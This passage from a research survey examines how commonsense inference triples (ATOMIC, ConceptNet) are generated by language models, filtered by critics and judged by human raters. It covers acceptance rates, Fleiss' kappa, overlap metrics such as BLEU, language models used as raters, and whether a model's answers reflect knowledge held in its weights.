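| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 4.38 million |
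| GPT-3, filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 3.68 million |
| GPT-3, filtered | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 3.25 million |
| GPT-3, filtered | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.33 million |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million |

Discarding the worst fifth of the triples was enough to raise the acceptance rate above that of the human-written triples. Stricter filtering also discarded many acceptable triples. The acceptance rates imply that the unfiltered collection held about 5.1 million acceptable triples and the strictest one about 2.4 million, so raters would have accepted roughly two thirds of the 4 million triples that the strictest filter removed.

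The strictest collection leaves out much that GPT-3 got right. That is acceptable for collecting training data, because the model can always write more, but it is a bigger problem for measuring what GPT-3 knew. The collection's 96.4 percent also reflects thousands of human judgements as well as GPT-3's own output.

With a strict critic, the share of sufficiently different triples rose from 68 to 80 percent, although such a critic might be expected to keep only safe, similar answers. West and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-3 may have used stock sentence patterns when its answers made no sense, which would have made the bad answers repetitive and easy to spot.

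Filtering also narrowed the gap between models. West and colleagues repeated the procedure on a small scale with GPT-J and T5-11B, which researchers could run themselves. Raters accepted about 72 percent of the unfiltered triples from each model, and around 90 percent after a critic kept only the best 30 percent. GPT-3 did better only when the critic kept just the best tenth. Raters then accepted all of GPT-3's triples and 90 percent of GPT-J's, but each model's test set had only 300 triples, so the difference was three triples out of 30.

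### Two kinds of error

West and colleagues noticed two kinds of bad triple among those the critic removed. In a logical misalignment, the event and the inference make sense separately but do not fit together. For example, the event is that a man cannot find his shirt, and the inference is that he is wearing a shirt. In what they call awkward phrasing, one part makes no sense by itself, such as a fire in the bath.

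To find out how much each kind contributed, they compared the full critic with versions that could use less information. One version received only the event and another only the inference. A third combined information from both but could not use how they fit together, so it could detect a strange event but not the missing shirt.

They scored the versions by average precision, which is 100 percent if a critic ranks every acceptable triple above every unacceptable one. A random ranking scored 79.3 percent because most triples were acceptable. The critic given only the inference scored 81.9 percent, the one given only the event 86.2 percent, and the one that considered both parts separately 87.1 percent. The full critic scored 94.0 percent. By this measure, about half of the full critic's advantage over a random ranking came from spotting parts that were bad by themselves, and the other half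 from checking whether the parts fit together.

The event alone predicted a triple's quality much better than the inference alone, which suggests that many triples were already flawed at the first step, when the events were generated. Each event leads to as many as 70 inferences, so a single strange event can produce many bad triples. Checking the 165,000 events before generating inferences from them would probably have removed much of what the critic later had to filter out.

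### Prompts for models that follow instructions

Developers have since trained their models to follow instructions, so a researcher can describe the relation and ask for an answer. A prompt that does this without solved examples is called zero-shot. It takes less work to write, but it lacks the examples that showed GPT-3 what kind of answer belonged to each relation.

In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a one-sentence definition for each of 12 ATOMIC relations. For each of 1,721 conversation turns, they gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 part of the conversation and the definitions, and asked for a list of possible next replies, one per relation. They then had a model rank the 12 definitions by how well they fitted each reply.

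At best, with GPT-4 both writing and ranking, the right definition came first only 24 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Overlapping definitions are probably part of the reason, as Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues also suspect. The definition for xNeed covers events or reasons that have to come before the conversation, and the one for isAfter covers what led to the current situation, so a single reply could easily satisfy both. Adding an example from COMET did not help GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but the definitions would still overlap for a newer one.

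Nobody seems to have published an acceptance rate for West and colleagues' seven relations on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison may be *Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to predict how readers would respond to stories on Reddit. Some of the ten dimensions in its taxonomy, such as why something happened and what might happen next, resemble ATOMIC's relations.

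Their prompt gave GPT-4o far more than a short event. It included the whole story, summaries of the preceding conversation and of the community's purpose and norms, and a description of the dimension. GPT-4o then filled in a template that began by referring to what many readers from that community would think and ended with a blank for a short phrase. The blank serves the same purpose as West and colleagues' unfinished sentence.

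To get varied answers, Mire and colleagues asked the model for up to three different inferences in one response instead of running the same prompt ten times. The model can then avoid repeating itself, but the answers no longer show how often it would give each one in independent runs.

Mire and colleagues also used GPT-4o's answers to train a smaller model. Across their surveys, people judged at least 94 percent of the inferences plausible and at least 78 percent likely. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-3's, because the raters knew the context and judged different kinds of inference. The smaller model's answers matched GPT-4o's less closely when Mire and colleagues trained it without the context, especially without the preceding conversation.

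A longer input also removes some of the ambiguity in ATOMIC's short events. A full story would usually make clear, for example, whether PersonX broke PersonY's arm in a fight or by accident. ATOMIC was designed to collect the assumptions people make without such context, and answers to a longer input reflect those assumptions less.

### Replacing the critic with questions

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) took their events from ATOMIC but replaced its relations with a simpler scheme. They wanted things that typically accompany an event but that people rarely mention. Unlike West and colleagues, they cleaned up the events first, which cut the list from 33,924 to 12,978. For each event, GPT-4o then suggested up to three things: a state the person is in, a smaller action within the event, and a next action. The prompt still included solved examples, and the model could leave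 a slot empty if it had no suitable answer.

Chi and colleagues filtered pairs of events and follow-ups by asking a language model 27 true-or-false questions about each pair, instead of training a critic. They rejected a pair if any answer was wrong. Some questions were about grammar, and others were about whether the follow-up was typical but not certain. "Linda listens" passes as a follow-up to "Mary gives Linda advice", but "Linda has a party" fails as a follow-up to "Mary arrives at Linda's party" because the event already implies it. The filter kept 4,155 of 19,827 pairs.

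This filter needs no training, but one of the researchers labelled 9,188 pairs by hand to work out the criteria, nearly as many as the 10,000 that West and colleagues' critic required. Its agreement with a human annotator, measured on 39 pairs, was modest, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model answered some questions so inconsistently that Chi and colleagues split them into several overlapping ones. Its answers to three further questions, about whether one event explained or resulted from the other, contradicted each other almost every time. This suggests that such a filter would work poorly on ATOMIC's causal relations, though a newer model might do better.

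In another part of the study, Chi and colleagues had models choose an answer rather than write one. They asked people and several models, including GPT-5.4, to rate how likely each follow-up was, using four options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Without the list of options, the phrase "how likely" pushed the models towards answering "likely". The researchers also reversed the order of the options half the time, in case the models tended to pick whichever came first. With the openly available models they used structured output, in which the software blocks any answer that does not fit a set format. This guarantees that a program can count the answer, but does not affect whether it is right.

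### Whether the relations are still needed

Some recent systems use the relations to search a text instead of generating new inferences. *Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns each relation into an instruction to find two matching items in a news article, such as a thing and what it is made of. COMET then generates its own answer, and a large difference between that answer and the article's counts as a possible sign of false news. In one of the paper's examples, an article claims that meat floss, a dried meat product, is made of cotton.

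Wang and colleagues report that adding this information improved existing detectors. But the approach treats COMET's answer as true, which is risky with social relations because much real news is about people doing things nobody expected.

For conversation, *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* runs COMET on both the dialogue and a description of the speaker's situation, and obtains answers for five relations from each. Other researchers use a general model to extend ATOMIC's material. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) checked 100 generated examples of one event preventing another and 100 of one event enabling another. About 97 percent of the preventing examples were accurate but only 76 percent of the enabling examples were, so high accuracy on one relation is weak evidence of high accuracy on another.

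One could also let the model choose its own relations instead of giving it a fixed list. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1 list facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then repeated the process for the people and things it had named. They obtained 100 million triples for $14,136, at about a seventh of the price per triple that West and colleagues had paid. According to an automated check, 75.5 percent of the triples were true. But the model also produced about 936,000 different relations, and merging those with the same meaning still left 381,000. The triples are encyclopedic facts rather than everyday inferences, but letting models choose their own relations would cause the same problem for ATOMIC, because nobody could compare two models that had answered different questions.

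Weak evidence also suggests that free-form answers are less useful. Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *MMCOMET*, added commonsense statements to prompts about images. Statements that a small model (8 billion parameters) wrote without fixed relations helped less than ATOMIC's triples, whether or not the triples came with pictures. But the test used only one such model and 100 examples per task. The triples may have helped more because of their fixed relations, or because the people who wrote ATOMIC gave better answers than the model could.

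## How raters decide that an inference is right

Most inferences in ATOMIC have no answer key, so researchers call an inference right when enough raters accept it. The result therefore depends on which labels the raters can choose from and how much they agree.

### The rating task

Hwang and colleagues first rewrote each triple in near-plain English, replacing xWant, for example, with "as a result, PersonX wants". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then gave each triple one of four labels.

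| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| always/often | always or often true | accepted |
| sometimes/likely | sometimes true, or likely | accepted |
| farfetched/never | false, or farfetched at best | rejected |
| invalid | makes no sense | rejected |

Three workers labelled each triple and the majority decided. They saw five triples at a time, all with the same relation. Workers who did not know enough about the things involved could decline to judge.

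To qualify, workers took a test of six triples, some of them tricky. Hwang and colleagues allowed for careful people disagreeing with them, so workers who got one wrong could still pass if they wrote a reasonable defence of their answer. Even so, the 173 workers who qualified mostly shared the researchers' judgement and probably agree with each other more than the public would.

Letting raters decline to judge a triple affects the scores slightly. Raters accepted almost the same share of triples from ATOMIC (88.5 percent) and from the commonsense part of ConceptNet (88.6 percent), but they declined to judge more of the ConceptNet triples and rejected fewer. Among the triples they did judge, they accepted about 90 percent from ATOMIC and 92 percent from ConceptNet.

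### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between raters is misleading when most of the triples are good. Two people who each accept nine triples in ten at random, without reading them, will still agree 82 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the triples. P_e is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

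Suppose three raters judge two batches of ten triples, one mostly good and one mixed.

| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 8 | 4 |
| Two accept, one rejects | 1 | 1 |
| One accepts, two reject | 1 | 1 |
| All three reject | 0 | 4 |
| Pairs that agree (P) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Expected by chance (P_e) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.73 |

A unanimous triple scores 1, and a split triple scores a third because only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Both batches average 0.87. In the mostly good batch, however, the raters accepted 27 of the 30 times, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The raters were equally consistent in both batches, but the mostly good batch gave them few chances to show that they could recognise a bad triple.

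Hwang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46. West and colleagues report a kappa of 0.408 and raw agreement of 90.5 percent for their ratings of whole collections. In a second round, raters judged the answers of several models, and raw agreement fell to 88.7 percent but kappa rose to 0.471. Kappa probably rose because this round had more bad triples, as raters rejected about half of the answers from an untrained GPT-2. All three kappas count as moderate agreement by the usual convention.

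### How much a small difference means

Taking the majority of three raters removes only some of the disagreement, so the same inference can pass with one group of raters and fail with another. If 60 percent of qualified workers would accept an inference, the majority of three chosen at random will accept it about 65 percent of the time.

Many of these accidents cancel out over thousands of triples, but scores can still shift between rounds. West and colleagues found that raters accepted 78.5 percent of GPT-3's triples in the first round and 73.3 percent in the second. They attribute the difference to variation among raters and to the switch from events written by GPT-3 to events from ATOMIC. A five-point gap between two separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

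Comparisons within a single round are safer, though the choice of questions can still affect the results. One of the small models that West and colleagues trained on GPT-3's triples scored 82.9 percent, against 81.5 percent for a similar model trained on human-written ones. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Their best model scored 87.5 percent, a lead that is much less likely to be due to chance.

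A score also depends on which relations go into it. Raters accepted 91.3 percent of the triples from the 2020 version of ATOMIC and 88.5 percent from the original, and Hwang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two. The 91.3 percent equals the unweighted average across the 23 relations, which counts NotDesires, with under 3,000 triples, as much as ObjectUse, with over 165,000. On the nine relations that both versions share, the new version averages 88.2 percent and the old one 88.5, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the added relations, most of which had higher acceptance rates. Weighting each relation by its number of triples would lower the new version's score to about 88 percent.

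### Plausible, typical and shared

Raters sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions, not because they are careless. For example, the worker who suggested wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat and the raters who called such uses farfetched may both have been right.

An inference is plausible if it could well hold, typical if it usually holds, and shared if most people would give or endorse it. Wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat is plausible but not typical. An inference can also be shared without being typical. For example, many people believe that going out with wet hair gives you a cold, and a rater who believes this will accept the inference whether or not it is true.

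The four labels do not separate these ideas. "Sometimes/likely" covers both things that happen occasionally and things that will probably happen, so one rater could reasonably choose it for the hat while another chose "farfetched". An acceptance rate also counts an inference that nearly always holds the same as one that holds occasionally.

Whether something seems plausible also depends on the circumstances a rater imagines. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) point out that a dropped glass may well bounce if it lands on a trampoline. They took 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to questions from two commonsense tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. People rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading a short argument for it, against it, or both. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which added no evidence about the situation. One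 argument was that a bedroom is a poor place to listen to the radio in private because many people share theirs.

Arguments against the correct answers to Social IQA questions lowered the answers' average rating from about 4.1 ("likely") to 2.7 (slightly below "plausible"). Arguments in favour raised the ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point on both tests, but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers become less sure of something obvious when someone argues for it.

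The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which may explain some of the change. But even among the new ratings, correct Social IQA answers scored more than a point higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one. Mentioning a costume party would probably raise the ratings for the popcorn bucket in the same way. ATOMIC's triples leave out such circumstances, so each rater has to imagine their own.

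Chi and colleagues measured typicality more directly. Their EventTyp corpus has 2,354 sets, each with an event, a follow-up meant to be typical and another meant to be atypical. For instance, when someone thanks their boss, the typical follow-up is that they mean it and the atypical one is that they are in tears, though both are plausible. Three people rated how likely each follow-up was, in answer to a question that began with "In general".

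People gave the typical follow-up a higher average rating than the atypical one in 80 percent of the sets that GPT-4o had helped to write. But a majority called the typical one likely and a majority called the atypical one unlikely in only 36 percent. A lower figure is expected, since this test requires two separate majorities. Even in 24 sets adapted from an earlier psychology experiment, the figure fell from 96 percent on the first test to 71 percent on the second. People can often tell which of two things is more typical without agreeing on where "unlikely" begins, and an acceptance rate depends on such a cut-off.

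People also disagree most near the cut-off. For *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had eight psycholinguistics students rate 120 sentences, in sets of four that differed only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a football with their hands on the pitch is a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. The students disagreed most about middle cases, such as the referee and the hockey player. Rating these sentences is simpler than rating ATOMIC triples because it does not involve judging what follows from an event, but the students still disagreed even though only the person performing the action changed within each set.

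### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Raters judge only the answers they see, so they don't mark a model down for never producing a plausible inference, such as that PersonX might be making the coffee because PersonY is the boss. A model can also score well by giving safe, vague answers. "PersonX feels good" fits thousands of events, and raters who see five triples at a time can't tell how often the model has already given that answer. GPT-3's answers about PersonX's feelings were repetitive in this way.

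Measuring a model's commonsense knowledge requires both precision and recall. Precision, which the acceptance rate estimates, is the share of the model's answers that are right. Recall is the share of all right answers that the model gives. Suppose people would accept 20 different motives for making someone coffee. A model that gives only "to be helpful" and "to be nice" has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent. A second model gives 15 motives, 12 of them good, so its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 60 percent. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, although the second has shown far more knowledge.

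Nobody has a complete list of acceptable motives for making coffee, let alone for every event, so researchers can measure recall only against a smaller list, such as another collection. Hwang and colleagues found that the 2020 version of ATOMIC contains 47.8 percent of the triples in the commonsense part of ConceptNet, partly because they had copied many of those triples into ATOMIC.

They also found that 9.3 percent of ATOMIC's triples appear in ConceptNet, although raters accepted about 90 percent of ATOMIC. When a triple has no match in another collection, it is usually because that collection lacks the triple or words it differently, not because the triple is wrong.

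Another option is to measure recall against everything the model produced. By that measure, West and colleagues' strictest filter had a recall of just under half. This measures what was lost in filtering, but not what GPT-3 never generated.

### Why comparing the wording fails

Human ratings are slow and cost money, so researchers often use automatic scores that compare a model's answer with answers written by people. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many of the model's words and short phrases also appear in the human-written answers. BLEU-2 is a variant that uses single words and pairs of words.

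Suppose the only reference answer for the coffee is "to be helpful". The answer "to be harmful" shares two of its three words and one of its two word pairs with the reference, which gives a BLEU-2 score of about 0.58. "To do PersonY a favour" shares only the word "to" and no word pairs, so it scores zero. Adding more reference answers helps, but people can express the same motive in far more ways than any list will include.

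Hwang and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings of the same answers. CIDEr, another overlap score, gives more weight to rarer words, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. The two COMET models are versions of the language models GPT-2 and BART trained on the 2020 version of ATOMIC.

| Model | Acceptance rate | BLEU-2 | CIDEr | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
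| GPT-3 | 73.0% | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.540 |
| COMET (GPT-2) | 72.5% | 0.248 | 0.653 | 0.638 |
| COMET (BART) | 84.5% | 0.286 | 0.658 | 0.639 |

Raters found GPT-3 and the GPT-2 version of COMET about equally good, but COMET's CIDEr score was almost four times as high. COMET had learned from thousands of crowdworkers' answers and probably picked up their phrasing, whereas GPT-3 had seen only a few examples. The BART version's acceptance rate was 12 points higher than the GPT-2 version's, but their CIDEr scores and BERTScores were nearly identical.

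Automatic scores also depend on the quality of the reference answers. TransOMCS is a collection of 18 million triples that a program extracted from web text, and raters accepted only 42 percent of a sample. Hwang and colleagues trained BART on it and compared the model's answers with other TransOMCS triples. The model's BERTScore was 0.678, the highest in the study, but raters accepted only 24 percent of its answers. It scored well because its answers resembled the reference triples, many of which were also bad.

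Overlap scores do have a use in finding near-duplicates, which is what West and colleagues used BLEU-2 for.

### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of triples quickly and needs no list of reference answers. It can recognise that doing someone a favour is a way of being helpful, which BLEU cannot do. The main question is whether its judgements match people's closely enough.

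The best recent evidence in favour comes from Baghel and colleagues. They tested whether six models agreed with the eight students about as well as the students agreed with each other, allowing a small margin. GPT-5.1 (at high reasoning effort) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed. The other four did not, though more reasoning generally improved agreement. The study is small, with only 120 sentences and eight raters from one field, but it uses the right standard, because a model should not have to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

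Models may also contain more information about plausibility than their answers show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence, reflect people's ratings of how probable various scenarios are.

Chi and colleagues tested models on EventTyp and reached a more negative conclusion, that models and people mostly do not share knowledge of what is typical. They tried 28 combinations of model and method and compared each one's verdicts with the majority vote of three people. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a kappa above 0.4 for both typical follow-ups (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51).

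That seems too strong for GPT-5.4. Its kappas are close to those between ATOMIC's human raters, although the tasks differ and Chi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. They also calculated kappa separately for typical and atypical follow-ups. If most follow-ups of one kind received the same verdict, chance agreement would have been high and kappa would have been low even for a good rater, as in the mostly good batch above.

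Chi and colleagues' finding about consistency is harder to explain away. They asked about some of the same events again, in a short conversation about a named person. The new wording should have made little difference, but the models were much less consistent than people. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same verdict more than 80 percent of the time for both kinds of follow-up.

Arguments also change models' ratings. Palta and colleagues gave their arguments to 17 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Arguments against an answer lowered the ratings of OpenAI's models by about 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for people. Arguments in favour raised the models' ratings by about 0.6 points, while people's overall average barely changed. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to show a model rater another model's explanation of its answer.

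Models may also favour text they wrote themselves, as earlier research had found. Palta and colleagues therefore reported results for OpenAI's models separately, since GPT-4o had written the arguments. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to arguments against an answer, but not consistently more strongly to arguments in favour.

A rater of ATOMIC triples must also notice when a true statement is listed under the wrong relation, such as a motive given as an effect. In the study by Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, GPT-4 did poorly at a similar task, often failing to identify which relation a reply was meant to express. It is unclear whether newer models still have this problem, because no study seems to have compared a 2026 model with people on ATOMIC's own triples and labels.

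The best model in Baghel and colleagues' study labelled only 57 percent of the "somewhat implausible" sentences correctly. An acceptance rate depends heavily on such borderline cases, because a triple rated "likely" passes and one rated "farfetched" fails. A model can probably judge clearly absurd inferences, such as that a man who cannot find his shirt is wearing it, but people should still judge the borderline ones.

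## What an answer shows about what the model knows

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues queried language models like databases. They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model, ranked the expected word first for 19 percent of 11,458 ConceptNet triples.

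"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tested encyclopedic facts with one template per relation, a fixed sentence with slots for the two items. A different template sometimes worked better, so the paper argues that its scores are only a lower bound on what a model knows. It compares this to a database that files employment under "works-for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", although the information is there.

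The scoring also failed to credit some good answers. For "A pond is for ___", ConceptNet's answer was "fish", but BERT-large ranked "swimming" first. For "Typing requires ___", the expected word was "speed", but the model ranked "patience" higher.

However, a score is a lower bound only if the right answers come from knowledge. On the largest set of encyclopedic facts, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation could have scored 22 percent, while BERT-large scored 32 percent. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT-large might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences. A score from a fixed template can therefore overstate a model's knowledge as well as understate it.

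### The argument from a good answer

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model knows why people make coffee for each other. With ATOMIC, the argument has four premises:

1. The model produces an inference, such as "to be helpful", in answer to the relation.
2. People accept the inference.
3. Neither the examples in the prompt nor a memorized copy of ATOMIC supplied it.
4. The inference survives a change of wording.

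The premises support the conclusion that the model holds this piece of common sense in its weights, but they don't prove it, because they rule out only the most likely other explanations. Human ratings test whether people accept the model's inference, and the other premises need separate checks.

### Whether the model answered the relation

A model responds to the sentence in the prompt, which may not accurately express the relation being tested. *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for each of the 23 relations in the 2020 version of ATOMIC, but several of the templates don't accurately express their relations.

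| Relation | What ATOMIC asks for | Template | What the template asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | PersonX's reason for the event | Because of [event], PersonX wanted ___ | a wish that the event gave PersonX |
| xAttr | how people see PersonX | [event] is seen as ___ | how people see the event |
| isAfter | something that came earlier | Something that happens after [event] is ___ | something that comes later |
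| xEffect | what happens to PersonX | As a result of [event], PersonX will ___ | anything PersonX will do or undergo |
| HasSubEvent | a part of the event | Something you might do while [event] is ___ | an action during the event |

For the event in which PersonX wants to learn how to swim, GPT-3 completed the xAttr template with "a good idea". Raters rejected this as a description of PersonX, but it is a sensible way to finish the sentence.

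The xEffect template is broader than its relation, so it can also elicit PersonX's plans. The HasSubEvent template is narrower than its relation because it covers only things people do. This excludes "become tired", which is one of ATOMIC's answers for someone who runs out of steam. If a model never gives such an answer, the template may be the reason.

Solved examples and fine-tuning reduce the problem, but the wording still matters. Da and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5-11B on 30 triples per relation and measured how many words its answers shared with people's answers. It scored 31.9 out of 100 with the templates above, but only 15.6 when they shuffled the templates so that each relation had another relation's wording. It scored 18.1 when a newly invented symbol stood for each relation, so a misleading sentence seems to have been no better than a meaningless label, and perhaps worse.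 Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but that is unlikely to explain why the score fell by half.

### What acceptance is worth

Da and colleagues used the same rating procedure as Hwang and colleagues, and no test event in either study appeared in the training triples. The models are long out of date, but together the two studies are still the most useful comparison of their kind.

| Model | Triples from ATOMIC | Acceptance rate |
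|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 36.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 3 per relation, in the prompt | 37.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 3 per relation, by fine-tuning | 40.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | about a million, by fine-tuning | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 | none | 39.9% |
| GPT-3 | 3 per relation, in the prompt | 71.7% |
| GPT-3 | 5 per relation, in the prompt | 73.0% |
| T5-11B | 3 per relation, by fine-tuning | 75.7% |
| T5-11B | about a million, by fine-tuning | 86.4% |
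| BART | about a million, by fine-tuning | 84.5% |
| BART without pretraining | about a million | 54.9% |

The lowest BART score matters most for judging what acceptance means. Hwang and colleagues trained a network with BART's design on ATOMIC alone, without first training it on ordinary text. Raters still accepted more than half of its answers. The test events were new to the network, so it couldn't have looked up the answers and must have learned which ones usually go with a relation and with certain words in an event. "Happy", for example, is a safe guess for how someone feels after many kinds of pleasant event.

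This network, trained on the triples without pretraining, scored 18 points higher than a GPT-2 XL that had learned from eight million web pages but had not been trained on the triples. A model can therefore have about half its answers accepted without having learned any common sense from ordinary text. The standard BART, which learned from 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages before it was trained on the same triples, had 84.5 percent of its answers accepted. Its lead of about 30 points over the network without pretraining is better evidence of what text contributes than its acceptance rate alone.

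### Where the answer came from

The examples in a prompt concern other events, so they don't contain the reason PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, but they can supply a stock answer. If one example ends with "to be helpful", a model can reuse the phrase for almost any favour. Da and colleagues averaged over five sets of examples to guard against a lucky or unlucky choice. Counting how many accepted answers repeat one from the examples would check for this reuse more directly.

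Memorization of ATOMIC is harder to rule out. Both versions are free to download, so any model trained on web pages collected since their release may also have trained on the triples. GPT-3's answers share few words with ATOMIC's, which is some evidence that it was not reciting them. That evidence does not apply to later models, and a model can also paraphrase what it has memorized.

A memorized triple is still literally parametric knowledge, but it shows what a crowdworker once wrote rather than what the model learned from ordinary text. It is also weak evidence of how the model would handle a different event.

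To avoid rewarding memorised answers, researchers can test a model on new events, such as those GPT-3 wrote for West and colleagues. This avoids ATOMIC's own list but favours situations GPT-3 was likely to generate. Researchers can also change a detail so that the memorised answer no longer fits. For example, if PersonX works in a café, the most likely motive for making the coffee is that it's PersonX's job, but a model that was only repeating a memorised answer would still give "to be helpful".

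A model can also produce a good answer by association. In *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) tested BERT and similar models on 32 ConceptNet relations. The models often failed to distinguish opposite relations, even when they completed individual triples correctly. What they had learned depended heavily on how likely one item of a triple was to appear given the other.

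The models are old, but it would still be useful to compare a model's answers about the same event across relations. If PersonX makes coffee, "coffee beans" is a good answer to what PersonX needs beforehand (xNeed), and a lack of beans is a good answer to what could get in the way. A model that had only linked coffee with beans might answer "coffee beans" to both questions, and its xNeed answer would look like knowledge if judged alone.

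In a related task, a model is given two items and has to name the relation between them. In *Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025), GPT-4o mini often failed to pick the right ConceptNet relation and tended to choose IsA, though it did much better with only five options. Results on this task are weaker evidence about common sense, because a model can know that people need beans to make coffee without knowing which label ConceptNet uses for that relation.

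### Whether the answer survives rewording

The most thorough test of rewording uses encyclopedic facts. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, prepared 100 templates for each of 41 relations. They wrote five per relation by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and had people remove the poor ones.

| How a fact counts as known | Llama3-8B, no examples | Llama3-8B, four examples |
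|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 34% | 73% |
| Best template for each relation | 71% | 77% |
| Any template gives the right answer | 88% | 86% |

Without examples, the same model could appear to know a third of the facts or nearly nine tenths of them, depending on how its knowledge was measured. Adding four examples that used the same template as the question removed most of the difference between an average template and the best one. Other templates still elicited some facts that the best one missed, so different facts seem to need different wordings.

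The most generous count probably includes some luck, since it gives a guessing model many chances to be right. Some templates also make a particular answer more likely. For the relation "instance of", Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text and measured the probability the model gave to each answer. "Science" received 8 percent on average, but 53 percent with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". If the right answer were "science", that template would make a model seem to know about a subject the prompt had not named.

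Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set a stricter standard. They collected eight answers to each question q and calculated the share that were right:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. By their definition, a model knows a fact only if g(q) is above one half for each of four questions. Two ask about the fact in the direction the source states it, and two ask in reverse. For instance, one question can ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other direction can ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

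This rule should be looser for ATOMIC because its questions have many good answers. A model that answers "to be helpful" one time and "because PersonY is the boss" the next has not contradicted itself. The researcher should therefore check whether people accept the answers to each wording, and repeat one wording several times to see how much the answers vary even when the wording doesn't change.

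The new wording must also keep the question the same. For isAfter, Da and colleagues' second set of templates has "Before [event], ___", where the correct answer is an earlier event. In their first template, the correct answer is a later one. A model could answer both correctly and still appear inconsistent.

### From a bad answer to ignorance

A model can answer badly and still have the knowledge. GPT-3 is a clear example, as PaLM was in the colour test. Three solved examples per relation raised GPT-3's acceptance rate from 39.9 to 71.7 percent.

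The most extreme case is HinderedBy, the relation about what could get in the way of an event. When GPT-2 XL was given no examples, raters accepted only about five of its answers to 378 questions (1.3 percent). Hwang and colleagues' fine-tuned BART reached 85 percent on the same relation. The two systems differ in both model and training, so comparing them can't show how much GPT-2 XL knew. But a score so close to zero suggests that GPT-2 XL often failed to give the kind of answer the prompt was meant to elicit, even if it had the relevant knowledge.

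Hwang and colleagues distinguish between encoding knowledge, which means having the information somewhere in the model's weights, and expressing it, which means stating it when asked. They suggest that fine-tuning on triples may give a model an interface for expressing what it already encodes, more than it teaches the model common sense. The test events were absent from the triples, so they reason that whatever the model had learned about those events must have come from ordinary text. They left it to later work to separate the two effects.

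The network without pretraining had encoded nothing from ordinary text, yet training on ATOMIC brought it to 54.9 percent. It evidently learned a good deal from the million triples about what to answer, as well as how to phrase it. This is why knowledge from pretraining needed to be separated from knowledge learned from ATOMIC. Bosselut and colleagues' original COMET has the same problem, as their comparison with an untrained network showed.

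Da and colleagues tried to separate the effects by fine-tuning on only 69 triples, three for each of 23 relations. That is far too few to teach a model about thousands of unrelated events, yet T5-11B reached an acceptance rate of 75.7 percent, within 11 points of the version trained on the full set. This is the best evidence for the interface reading, although it lacks a fair baseline. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it, so Da and colleagues reported no acceptance rate for it before fine-tuning.

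The same 69 triples raised GPT-2 XL's score only from 36.6 to 40.1 percent, but the full training set raised it to 72.5 percent. Either a smaller model needs many more examples to learn the interface, or GPT-2 XL learned much of its common sense from ATOMIC, and we can't tell which from these scores.

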